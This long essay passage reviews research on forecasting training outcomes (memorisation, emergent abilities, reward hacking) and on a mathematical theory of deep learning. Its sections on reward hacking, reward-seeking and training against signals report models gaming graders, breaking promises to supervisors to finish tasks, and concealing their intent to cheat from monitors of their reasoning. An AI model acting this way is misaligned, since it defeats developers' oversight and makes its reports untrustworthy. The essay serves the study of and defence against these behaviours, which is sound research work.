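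Texts predicted to be memorised nearly always are, but the predictions miss too many others. If the large model is going to memorise 1,000 sensitive texts, the model with 1.4 billion weights would identify about 550 of them and miss the other 450. Recall is good only once most of the training budget has been spent.

In this study, a smaller, fully trained model predicted memorisation with a recall of 0.80 for about 58% of the compute, compared with 0.71 for a checkpoint at the same compute. The comparison is rough because the team scored checkpoints only on the first 23 million training sequences. Biderman and colleagues cite the study as evidence that checkpoints are better predictors than smaller, fully trained models, and suggest that the course of training holds information that its endpoint lacks. The figures do not support this when compute is taken into account. An earlier draft had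 reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code.

With budgets above about 10% of the full run, the best predictor was the smallest model that could use up the budget. The team recommends placing the sensitive texts early in the trial model's data so that the trial covers them. All these forecasts use behavioural data, the text that models produce. The team did not test whether activations or gradients would reveal the missing texts sooner.

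### Forecasting abilities that have not appeared

On some tasks, accuracy stays at chance until models become good enough and then starts to rise, which researchers call emergence. Researchers can use scaling laws to extrapolate accuracy once it has started to rise, but not while it is still at chance.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to make the line move sooner. When they fine-tuned weak models on examples of a task, accuracy began to rise at an earlier point, and more examples shifted that point further. They described accuracy as a function of the pretraining loss L:

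accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

B is the accuracy of guessing, E is the loss at which the ability appears, and A sets how fast accuracy then rises. If B is 25%, E is 2.0 and A is 50 percentage points per nat, a model with a loss of 2.2 is still guessing, while a model with a loss of 1.8 scores 35%. The value of E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

The researchers fitted these constants to fine-tuned models. They then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt and computed E, the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning. They call the fitted curve an emergence law.

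To test it, they used checkpoints of a 3-billion-weight OpenLLaMA model to predict when four abilities would appear in the versions with 7 and 13 billion weights. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true point. They then left out the strongest of the small checkpoints to see how early they could have made the forecast. On the knowledge test MMLU, the forecast worked using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show the ability. The reduction was 3.9 times for school mathematics problems, 2.3 times for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 times for common-sense questions.

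These are good results for a problem that had no method, but they are less certain than they look. The larger models already existed, and the researchers compared formulas for E(D) on the same four tasks, so hindsight may have helped them choose. The mathematics forecast also failed at one point between two successes. An error of 0.1 nats is not always small, either. In a separate forecast for LLaMA 2, a gap of 0.15 nats corresponded to the difference between 70 billion weights and about 325 billion.

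That forecast, the study's only truly prospective result, concerned APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which every LLaMA 2 model scored close to zero. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would most likely appear at 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger model to check this on. They also note that OpenAI had predicted the performance of models trained with up to 1,000 times the compute, for abilities that had already begun to appear in smaller models.

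A lead of two to four times can still be useful. Using only small models, Snell and colleagues correctly predicted which of two pretraining datasets would produce the MMLU ability sooner. They again used behavioural measures, loss and test accuracy. They do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up an internal change or brings out an ability the model already has, and internal signals might help researchers find out.

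### Predicting reward hacking

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and each update makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader's score only approximates what the developers want, so the model can earn a higher score without doing the job better, which is called reward hacking.

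In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) tried to predict when reward hacking would happen in models about the size of GPT-2. A second network, the reward model, graded the models' answers, and two outside language models rated the same answers for helpfulness. Abahana compared answers to the same prompt at successive checkpoints and counted a change as reward hacking if the reward rose while the main outside rating fell. This happened in 127 of 1,920 comparisons, or 6.6%.

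A simple statistical model then predicted these cases from measurements taken at the earlier checkpoint. Given one case that turned into hacking and one that did not, it gave the first a higher risk score 82% of the time (a ROC-AUC of 0.82), compared with 50% for guessing.

ROC-AUC doesn't depend on how rare hacking is, so it makes the forecast look more useful than it would be in practice. About 38 of the roughly 576 test cases were hacking. At the threshold Abahana reports, the forecast flagged about 180 cases, including about 30 of the 38, so five out of six flags were false. Abahana therefore recommends using the score to decide which answers to review first, not to certify a model as safe.

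Even that result may overstate how well hacking can be predicted. The strongest predictor was a high outside rating beforehand, and a low reward beforehand also predicted hacking. The study counts a case as hacking when the outside rating falls and the reward rises. Noisy scores that start high tend to fall and those that start low tend to rise, so part of the forecast's apparent success may come from chance fluctuation. The test cases also came from the same prompts and training runs as the cases used for fitting, so the result may not carry over to a new run.

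The inputs were mostly scores and properties of the text, such as its length and repetitiveness, along with a measure of how far the model's output probabilities had drifted. None came from the weights, gradients or activations of the model in training. Only the uncertainty of the reward model, which is a separate network, required access to a network's internals.

### A forecast from the weights

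Yuchen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, did use an internal signal. They studied the total change that reinforcement learning makes to a weight matrix. The largest singular value s of this change, with its two singular vectors u and v, gives the best approximation that uses a single pair of directions:

change in W ≈ s·uvᵀ.

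Keeping only this part of the change preserved over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This part also grew along a nearly straight line during training, so Yuchen's group could calculate the final weights from a short early stretch and skip the rest of the run. This made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. They tested the pattern on 13 language models and 10 training algorithms.

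Developers can act on this forecast, which comes from the weights. But it predicts that the run will continue as it has, whereas a warning sign has to indicate a change. Leaving the straight line might be a reason to check a run, but someone would first have to count how often healthy runs leave it too.

### What reinforcement learning selects for

Training can also change why a model gives good answers. One model may do what its developers want, while another, called a reward-seeker, does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart.

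Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, set the two against each other. They used checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They made two copies of a checkpoint and fine-tuned them on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other copy's documents described the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. (A model might have recognised the same information in a prompt as a test, so the researchers taught it through training instead.)

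| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The copies differed only in their documents, so what they had learned about the grader must have caused the gap. To check whether the gap grew because later checkpoints absorb any document more readily, the researchers also tested conflicts between users and company leaders, with no grader involved. Across 14 coding tests, sensitivity to the grader tended to rise during the run, while sensitivity in these other conflicts changed comparatively little. The size of the trend varied from test to test.

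The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, using published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One small replication on a different model can't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seekers.

Both studies measured behaviour. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a possible earlier sign, the model's ability to tell that a wrong solution would pass a limited set of tests. The method is to ask every checkpoint the same questions about the same solutions. Tuning on human feedback partly suppressed open hacking but coincided with a stronger form of this ability, so a falling rate of hacking can be misleading.

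In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), Teun van der Weij and co-authors give a mathematical account of why some traits spread during such training. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been verbal.

*Physics of RL*, an essay based on a toy model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A simple calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose that a strategy earns an extra reward r over ordinary answers, and that its odds relative to them grow exponentially with the number of training steps t in which it pays off:

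odds(t) = odds(0) × e^(rt).

(Here r includes the learning rate.) Suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts at odds of 1 to 100, while the strategy of working out what the grader rewards, which works in every environment, starts at 1 to 1,000. Suppose also that the run is long enough to multiply by 400 the odds of anything that is always rewarded. With a single environment, the trick ends at odds of 4 and the general strategy at 0.4, so the trick is more common. With ten environments sharing the same number of steps, each environment's trick is rewarded in only a tenth of the steps, so its odds grow by a factor of 400^(1/10), or about 1.8, and end at 0.018. The general strategy still reaches 0.4, making it 22 times as common as each trick.

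The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar trade-off. When reward-seeking is rarer at the start, training has to be more varied for reward-seeking to dominate. The boundary between the conditions where it dominates and those where it doesn't is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes.

Exponential growth would also make such traits hard to catch with behavioural tests. A trait whose odds double every 100 steps takes about 1,000 steps to go from appearing in one answer in a thousand to one in two. At the start, a test of 300 answers would have only a 26% chance of containing at least one example. If developers could measure the growth rate, they could act while the trait was still rare.

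### Acting before and during training

Developers can change what a model learns by choosing its data, without relying on any warning signal. In the Deep Ignorance project, Kyle O'Brien and co-authors trained three models with 6.9 billion weights each on differently filtered versions of a text collection, each for 550 billion tokens. The filters removed text used as a stand-in for knowledge about biological hazards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the filtered models did not acquire this knowledge and that it was difficult to restore by fine-tuning. Removing knowledge after training often only suppresses it, so these results are good evidence that acting earlier can work better.

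A later study by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They labelled examples using a language model's internal features, then used the labels to train classifiers that need little compute. Filtering this way removed the unwanted ability with less harm to useful ones. But filtering can have side effects. In one experiment by Jaydeep Borkar and co-authors, deleting some people's personal information made a model more likely to memorise the information that remained.

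Gradient routing leaves the data alone. For each training example x, the developer chooses a mask m(x), a list of ones and zeros with one entry per weight, and the update becomes

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·m(x) ⊙ ∇L(x; θ(t)),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. If every example about a dangerous subject may change only one block of weights, the developer can later switch that block off. The routing does not make a model safer until someone does so, and it depends on labelling the right examples before training.

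Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and co-authors introduced in 2025 for fine-tuning, come closer to using an internal signal to steer training. A persona vector is a direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to a trait such as flattery or malice. It is the average activation for answers with the trait minus the average for answers without it. During fine-tuning, movement along this direction correlated strongly with changes in the model's behaviour. The vector can also be used to screen data before fine-tuning, because training examples that lie far along it tend to produce the trait.

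To prevent a trait, developers add its vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning and remove it when training ends. The vector already supplies the shift that the training examples would otherwise produce, so the updates build less of the trait into the weights. The method only covers traits named in advance, and a vector found in one model or on one kind of text may not work on another.

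Activations can also help predict how fine-tuning will turn out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a 2026 study in which activation features predicted emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations.

### Joining the steps into a loop

*Understanding AI from the Inside* combines these methods into a procedure for use during a training run. Developers decide in advance what range is acceptable for some quantity and what they will do if it leaves that range. They measure the quantity at every checkpoint and intervene if it goes out of range, for example by changing the data or returning to an earlier checkpoint. They then re-evaluate the model to see whether the problem has gone and stays away as training continues. Setting the range in advance matters most for the evidence, because each alarm is then a prediction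 that can turn out to be wrong.

The range also has to account for the consequences of mistakes. If one alarm in six is right and the intervention always works, developers intervene six times for every failure they avoid. This is worthwhile only if one failure is worse than six interventions. Going back a few hundred steps to save a run worth millions would easily be worthwhile, but discarding a month of training to prevent a minor flaw would not.

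According to the survey, no published system runs the whole loop at scale. Moonshot automatically capped attention scores in Kimi K2, but only to keep training numerically stable. Nobody has automatically controlled a capability or an unwanted behaviour in this way in a model of that size.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Qu, 2026) combines more of the steps than earlier work. Qu built a monitor from the internal activity of an early checkpoint of a coding model, without any model-written examples of reward hacking. After reinforcement learning made hacking more common in a later checkpoint, the unchanged monitor detected it and located where in an answer it occurred. When Qu used the same internal signal to guide training, the model hacked less and produced more honest solutions than without this guidance.

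This is better evidence than a signal chosen in hindsight, because the monitor existed before the behaviour became common. However, the monitor detects hacking that is already happening and does not forecast it. Using a monitor to guide training also creates a new risk.

### When training acts on the signal

Using a signal in training can make it less informative, as Bowen Baker and co-authors at OpenAI found in 2025. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether the model has taken a forbidden shortcut. The researchers penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. The researchers advise against putting strong training pressure on written reasoning.

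Scores can go wrong in the same way. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained one model with a grader that agreed with a panel of stronger graders on 76% to 82% of judgements. Reward rose sharply during training while the panel's scores levelled off. The model's score on HealthBench, an independent medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a grader that agreed with the panel 92% of the time, the HealthBench score was still improving at the last checkpoint. The more accurate grader stayed useful for longer, at least within the length of these runs.

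Both of these signals are outputs, and a model can change what it writes about a shortcut while still taking the shortcut. Whether internal signals are safer depends on how closely they are tied to the behaviour. Some, such as sharpness, are hardly tied to it. Sharpness can fall without any change in a network's outputs, so a penalty on it need not affect behaviour.

The BERT experiments support the same conclusion, since encouraging syntactic attention did not improve the model's grammar. A probe has a similar weakness because it measures one direction in the activations, and if training penalises that direction, the network may carry the same information along another one. The result for written reasoning doesn't show how often this would happen, because a model can sometimes leave out a written sentence, but it needs its activations for computation as well as for carrying the signal.

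Training directly against a signal puts much more optimisation pressure on it than using it to decide when to stop a run or inspect the data. When the signal is added to the loss, every update pushes all the weights towards whatever lowers the reading, including changes that leave intact the behaviour it is meant to detect. Developers who instead train eight versions of a model and keep the one with the best reading are selecting among only eight outcomes.

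Filtering data by an internal signal is milder still, but a filter that looks for obvious signs of a trait would miss some data that transmit it. Alex Cloud and co-authors showed in their work on subliminal learning that a model can pick up another model's hidden bias from data that seem unrelated to the bias, such as lists of numbers.

Developers can limit the damage by keeping a second measurement out of training, as the HealthBench comparison did. If the signal used in training improves while the second measurement stalls, the signal has probably stopped tracking what they care about. Developers can test a monitor like Qu's by checking whether it still detects the hacks that remain after it has guided training.

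## Can there be a mathematical theory of training?

Forecasts of memorisation, new abilities and reward hacking extend patterns researchers found in earlier runs. A mathematical theory would derive these patterns from the network's design, its data and the update rule. Simon and colleagues argue that pieces of this theory already exist. They group the evidence into five lines and match each with a method from physics.

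| Line of evidence | Example in deep learning | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable cases | The linear network that learns its modes one after another | The hydrogen atom |
| Simplifying limits | Networks of infinite width | A gas with infinitely many molecules |
| Empirical laws | Scaling laws; sharpness levelling off at 2/η | Kepler's and Boyle's laws |
| Understanding of training settings | Rules for adjusting the learning rate to a network's width | The Reynolds number, which predicts whether a flow is turbulent |
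| Universal behaviour | Similar representations in different models | Different materials behaving alike near a critical point |

Solvable cases show that some networks have simple mathematics, but theorists chose those networks because they could solve them. Empirical laws and universal behaviour are stronger evidence for a theory, since they appear in networks that engineers built without trying to make them follow simple laws.

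### Seven demands and six criteria

Simon and colleagues list seven properties that a theory of training should have. It should be fundamental, starting from the actual training procedure and eventually explaining any assumptions it makes. It should be mathematical and predictive, making predictions that simple experiments can check. It should be comprehensive, covering the training process, the representations and the final weights together. It should also be intuitive, useful to engineers, and humble, meaning explicit about where it stops working.

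Biderman and colleagues instead use Thomas Kuhn's criteria: accuracy, internal consistency, consistency with other theories, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. (Kuhn counted five, treating the two kinds of consistency as one.) The lists overlap on accuracy and simplicity. By scope, Kuhn means that a theory explains more than it was built to explain, which is close to the other list's requirement that a theory be comprehensive. But his list doesn't require a theory to be mathematical or derived from first principles.

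A theory of training could make predictions that satisfy Kuhn without being a mechanics. Biderman and colleagues illustrate this kind of prediction with an orchid from Madagascar whose nectar lies at the end of a tube nearly 30 cm long. In 1862, Darwin reasoned that some moth must have a tongue long enough to reach it, and naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. Scaling laws, by contrast, are mathematical as well as predictive and useful, but nobody has derived them, so they fail the first of Simon's demands.

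### Networks of infinite width

A network with billions of weights has too many to follow one by one. Physicists have the same problem with the molecules in a gas, and solve it by treating their number as infinite, which makes the averages exact. Theorists likewise treat a network's width, the number of neurons in each layer, as infinite.

The calculation starts from the outputs instead of the weights. Take the squared error ½Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over the training examples and very small steps. The output for any input x then changes at the rate

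df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) · (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

Here ∇f(x) lists the slope of the output with respect to each weight. Researchers call K the neural tangent kernel. K is large when the outputs for two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, so correcting the error on one input also changes the output for the other.

Suppose there are two training examples, and K is 2 for each example with itself and 1 between them. If the network makes the same error on both, each correction helps the other, and the errors shrink at the rate 2 + 1 = 3. If the errors are equal and opposite, the corrections partly cancel, and the rate is 2 − 1 = 1. At t = 1, 5% of a shared error is left, but 37% of an opposite one. The network therefore learns what the examples have in common before it learns what distinguishes them, and anyone who knows K can calculate this without training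 the network.

The difficulty is that K depends on the weights, which move. In 2018, Arthur Jacot (later one of the paper's fourteen authors) and his co-authors showed that K stays fixed in an infinitely wide network with the usual scaling. A network with one hidden layer of n neurons shows why. Its output is

f(x) = (1/√n) × Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ · x).

Because of the factor in front, the output changes by only about 1/√n when a single weight changes by 1. Gradient descent therefore moves each weight by about 1/√n. All n movements push the output in the right direction, so together they change it by about n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1. With 10,000 neurons, each weight needs to move by only about 0.01. In this kind of training, called lazy training, the network fits the data while its neurons barely change.

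With K fixed, training is as easy to analyse as linear regression. Theorists can use K and the structure of the data to calculate how well such a network will do on new examples, and Simon and colleagues report that the calculations match experiments. But a network with fixed neurons learns no features, and the theory often predicts that networks need far more data than they do.

Replacing 1/√n with 1/n gives a different limit. The network's output can now change by 1 only if each weight moves by about 1, however wide the layer is. The neurons must therefore change, so even an infinitely wide network can learn features. Theorists track the distribution of neurons, much as physicists track the density of a gas, but the equations are much harder to solve.

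Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, explain the source of the difficulty. The equation for the outputs is exact even when K changes, but it doesn't determine how K changes. That depends on the second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, whose changes depend on the third derivatives, and so on without end. Other theorists avoid this endless sequence by holding K fixed, by choosing a special limit, or by tracking more quantities in a particular model.

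Zhang and colleagues keep K and treat the rest statistically, by counting how many settings of the weights produce each function. They conclude that training noise makes a network learn fastest in the directions that most settings allow, which for ReLU networks are the smooth ones. This would explain a preference for simple functions without freezing anything. However, the derivation assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction, which they acknowledge is not true of noise from ordinary batches.

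### Carrying a learning rate from a narrow model to a wide one

The most useful result of this work concerns the learning rate. Developers find a good rate by trial and error, which is too expensive with a very large model. A rate tuned on a small model is usually wrong for a large one, because the best rate falls as the network gets wider.

A rough calculation for the Adam optimiser shows why. A neuron in a hidden layer adds up n inputs, each of size about 1 and multiplied by a weight. Adam changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient. The sign of each change matches its input, so the changes add up and the neuron's total moves by about ηn. With η = 0.001 and n = 256, the total moves by about 0.26 per step, which is reasonable, but with n = 4,096 it moves by about 4.1, which is far too much. To keep the movement the same, the developer has to divide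 the learning rate by 16.

Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked this out for whole networks in 2021. They wrote each setting as a constant multiplied by a power of the width,

η = η₀ × width^c,

and asked which powers c keep training from either exploding or stalling as the width grows. Every choice that passes leads to one of two kinds of limit. In one, the features stay frozen. In the other, which they named the maximal update parameterisation, or µP, the features keep changing. Since most tasks require learned features, the theory recommends µP.

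Yang and co-authors tested the recommendation in 2022 on transformers of different widths trained on Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell as the models got wider under standard scaling but stayed nearly the same under µP, so developers could tune a narrow model and reuse its η₀ for a wider one. A model one sixteenth as wide has about 1/256 as many weights in its hidden layers, so 100 trial runs on the same number of tokens take about 39% of the compute of one full run.

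The theory does not fully explain this success. It describes the limit of infinite width, while real models have widths far smaller than the size of their datasets. Whether a learning rate carries over to wider models depends on how soon the best value settles as width grows, which the limit alone doesn't determine. Simon and colleagues cite work suggesting that a few statistics of the weight matrices settle early and largely determine the best learning rate.

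Theorists have also found rules for the batch size. In plain gradient descent, processing N examples in batches of B takes N/B steps. The progress along the average gradient is proportional to η × N/B, and the variance that batch noise adds is proportional to

(N/B) × η²/B = N(η/B)².

In plain gradient descent, the training path depends mainly on η/B, the learning rate divided by the batch size, so doubling both leaves the path nearly unchanged. Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, which shrinks as 1/√B when noise dominates, so the path depends on η/√B instead. Making batches four times as large therefore calls for a fourfold increase in the learning rate with plain gradient descent, but only a twofold increase with Adam. These rules break down when batches get large enough.

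### Are real networks approximations to infinite ones?

Simon and colleagues identify an assumption behind most of this work, which they call the Discretization Hypothesis. It says that a real network is a coarse version of one with infinite width and depth. Weather simulations are coarse in a similar way, because they divide the air into cells and get closer to the true equations as the cells shrink. Finite learning rates, batches and datasets may also be approximations of this kind.

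The one-weight network with the loss (6 − 2w)² shows what the hypothesis means for the learning rate. Under gradient flow, its error shrinks by a factor of e^(−8η) in the time that one step covers. For η = 0.05 that factor is 0.67, while the actual step gives 0.60. Ten steps of 0.005 cover the same time and give 0.66, which is closer. But at η = 0.3, gradient flow would shrink the error to 9%, while the actual step overshoots and makes the error 1.4 times as large. With a large enough learning rate, training can therefore diverge where gradient flow converges.

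If the hypothesis is right, finite size should generally make a network worse, and it should be worth accepting only because it saves data, time, memory or computation. According to Simon and colleagues, a general benefit that only finite size could provide would refute the hypothesis.

That condition is demanding, and it leaves some room to defend the hypothesis against apparent counterexamples. Large learning rates, for example, lower the sharpness, which sometimes seems to improve results on new data. A critic could call that a benefit of finite steps, but the central flow reproduces the effect of full-batch steps with a smooth motion and an added penalty on curvature, so finite steps aren't the only way to get the benefit. The example therefore doesn't refute the hypothesis, though only because the theorists changed the limit to include the effects of finite steps.

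Theorists also have to choose which infinite network to use as an approximation. In a deep network whose layers each add something to a running total, multiplying each layer's contribution by 1/depth gives one limit, and multiplying it by 1/√depth gives another. Transformers trained near the two limits reach different kinds of solution, and theorists don't yet know which matters more. The order of the limits matters too. If the width goes to infinity while the dataset stays fixed, the network can fit every example perfectly, and the theory no longer predicts the steady gains that developers see from larger models. To explain those gains, theorists have to let the model and the data grow together.

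### Scaling laws and their exponents

The gains follow a simple formula. Within one family of designs, the final loss depends in a regular way on the model's size, the amount of data and the compute. For compute C, the usual form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α),

where E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Jared Kaplan and co-authors published the best-known version in 2020, with straight lines on logarithmic axes for all three quantities.

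Under a power law, multiplying the compute by a fixed factor always removes the same fraction of the removable loss. With α = 0.05, ten times the compute removes 11% of it. Halving it takes about a million times (2^20) the compute with α = 0.05 but only about a thousand times (2^10) with α = 0.1, so a small difference in the exponent can make a target loss impractical to reach.

Nobody can reliably calculate these exponents before training. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations. One attributes the law to power laws within the task itself. Suppose a model learns skills in order of how often they are needed, and the kth most common skill accounts for a share of the loss proportional to k^−(1+α). After the model has learned the first n skills, the remaining loss is the sum of the other skills' shares, which is roughly proportional to n^(−α). The loss therefore follows a power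 law whose exponent comes from the data. Another explanation is based on the number of dimensions along which the data vary, and a third on the way networks pack many features into few neurons.

Several mechanisms can produce the same curve, so the curve alone isn't enough to identify the mechanism. Simon and colleagues consider the decisive test to be predicting the exponents from measurements of the data, the design and the optimiser made beforehand. They report recent progress but no method that works across realistic settings. They also take the regularity of the loss as a strong sign that a simple explanation exists. This is reasonable to hope, but it doesn't follow from the regularity, because an average over thousands of skills can be smooth even if each skill develops in its own complicated way.

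Simple laws also describe parts of the network other than its loss. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and co-authors reported in 2024 that, after training, the first layer's weight matrix W₁ roughly satisfies

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average of ∇ₓf(x) ∇ₓf(x)ᵀ,

where ∇ₓf(x) contains the slopes of the output with respect to the inputs, such as pixels. If the answer depends on only three pixels, these slopes are zero for all the others, and the first layer's weights concentrate on those three. The rule is inexact, but it often predicts the matrix's main directions very well. Theorists have only partly explained it.

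### When the loss suddenly fell faster

In November 2026, OpenAI released data that show how far a scaling law can be trusted. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards progress in predicting text as the key to understanding advances in AI.

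Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on the same unseen text from OpenAI's codebase. Until February 2026, the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. After that, it fell by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast.

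A single scaling law with steadily growing compute would produce the opposite pattern. If the removable loss is 0.5, α is 0.05 and compute grows fourfold every year, the loss falls by 0.033 in the first year, 0.031 in the second and 0.029 in the third. To make the first year's fall seven times as large, compute would have to grow about 300,000-fold that year. These numbers are invented, but more compute alone still seems an unlikely explanation. OpenAI probably also changed its recipe, and so changed A, α or E.

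In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, proposes a fairly ordinary version of this, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power that had been available all along. gw presents this as the default hypothesis, not as established fact. The published curve can't show whether it is correct, because it plots loss against release date rather than compute.

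The sudden change does not refute scaling laws. A law fitted to one recipe forecasts what that recipe will achieve with more resources, but not when somebody will find a better recipe. Biderman and colleagues note that developers use such forecasts to plan runs and to notice when one is going wrong. With a theory that derived A, α and E from the design and the data, researchers could at least compare recipes nobody had tried.

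The law also doesn't cover what happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

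### Why many researchers doubt that a theory will come

Able researchers have worked on the theory of neural networks for decades, and sceptics ask why they should succeed now. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, that experiments now produce results quickly, that many more researchers have joined from other fields, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. These points show that past failure doesn't prove a theory impossible, but they give less reason to expect success, because a field can have good data and many researchers and still find no simple laws.

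Biderman and colleagues respond to sceptics who argue that training is too complex or too random for any theory. They argue that thermodynamics, quantum mechanics and genetics all use statistics to describe random processes well. They accept that theories of AI may be approximate and limited to certain domains. Their answer works because averages over many runs can follow laws even when each run is random.

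Another objection is that the networks theorists understand are far too simple to help explain a large language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of the whole model will take a long time, but point to "local theories" of its parts that are already useful. Their examples include scaling laws, µP, optimisers based on theory, and methods that use the neural tangent kernel to trace a model's behaviour to its training data. µP is a good example, but scaling laws are a weaker one because researchers found them by experiment and cannot yet explain them with theory.

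One can also accept all of these results and still reject the claim in the paper's title, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. On this view, the paper argues more convincingly that some theory will exist than that it will be useful or broad. Most of the theory so far has explained effects that experimenters already knew about. µP is the main exception, but the rough calculation for Adam gives its central rule in a few lines, and a developer could also find the rule by training models of several widths. Even a complete theory of coarse averages would leave out what most people want explained. It would not reveal which algorithm a particular network had learned, and nobody could use it to check whether a model was safe.

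The point about breadth is correct, and Simon and colleagues largely concede it. They write that the theory should not try to describe everything, because a map as detailed as the world would be useless. That is a sensible aim for a mechanics, but narrower than the title suggests.

The point about usefulness is partly right. The short calculation explains the rule for one layer. Yang and Hu also showed that only two kinds of limit are possible, which a few experiments could not establish. Theory has predicted some effects, such as ungrokking, before anyone saw them, though only in small networks. But it has not yet produced a second result that developers of large models rely on as they could rely on µP.

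### Is the secret in the data?

Some researchers think theorists are studying the wrong thing and that the explanation for a network's performance may lie in the data, because very different designs often do equally well. Convolutional networks and transformers reach similar accuracy on images when they have the same compute, data and training recipe. Image generators of different designs even produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

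The no-free-lunch theorem also shows that the data must matter. Averaged over every possible way of labelling the unseen examples, no learning method does better than guessing. Networks succeed because real data have structure they can use. Natural images and sounds, for instance, share certain statistical patterns, and word frequencies in most languages follow a power law.

However, the theorem is equally a reason to study the learner. A method can generalise only if it favours some patterns over others, and the data can't supply that preference. Rich and lazy networks can fit the same training examples and still make different predictions on new ones. Simon and colleagues are right to answer that a theory must cover both the learner and the data, but in doing so they concede that half of the theory is largely missing.

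The best-developed models of data are very simple. In a single-index model, the inputs are random numbers and the right answer depends on only one combination of them:

y = g(u · x),

where u is a fixed direction and g a nonlinear function. With 1,000 inputs, a network that can turn its neurons towards u needs to learn little more than that direction and the shape of g. A method with fixed features can't adapt in this way. Theorists have proved that networks which learn features need fewer examples than kernel methods on such tasks. This explains one advantage of feature learning, but a photograph or a paragraph has no single direction u.

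### Will AI get there first?

Simon and colleagues also consider the objection that AI will work out the theory before people do. They reply that theory is already useful, that the breakthroughs will more likely come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that people who want to oversee AI need a theory they can understand.

The second reply quickly became outdated. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Several of the open problems also suit automated research. For example, AI could well find a formula for scaling exponents before people do, because a program can check a proposed formula's numerical predictions against thousands of small runs.

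The third reply doesn't depend on who discovers the theory. If an AI system produced a correct one, the people supervising such systems would still have to understand it well enough to use it. That is a good reason to want a theory people can understand, but a weaker reason for people to do all the work of finding it.

### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues don't expect learning mechanics to explain everything about a model. They compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they also see a need for a psychology that studies a model's abilities, personality and goals. Equations are a poor tool for questions of meaning. For example, nobody can write down a formula for telling dogs from cats by their pixels, so engineers train networks to do it.

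Learning mechanics could test assumptions that interpretability researchers often make: that a feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations, that a circuit occupies an identifiable part of the network, that each feature matters for only a few inputs, and that networks build complex computations from simpler ones. A theory could show when training produces such structure, but it would first need a precise definition of a feature, which researchers still lack.

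Interpretability would in turn give theorists things to explain. This has already begun, with mathematical models of induction heads and of the rotation method for modular addition. Researchers had to find each mechanism before anyone could ask why training produces it.

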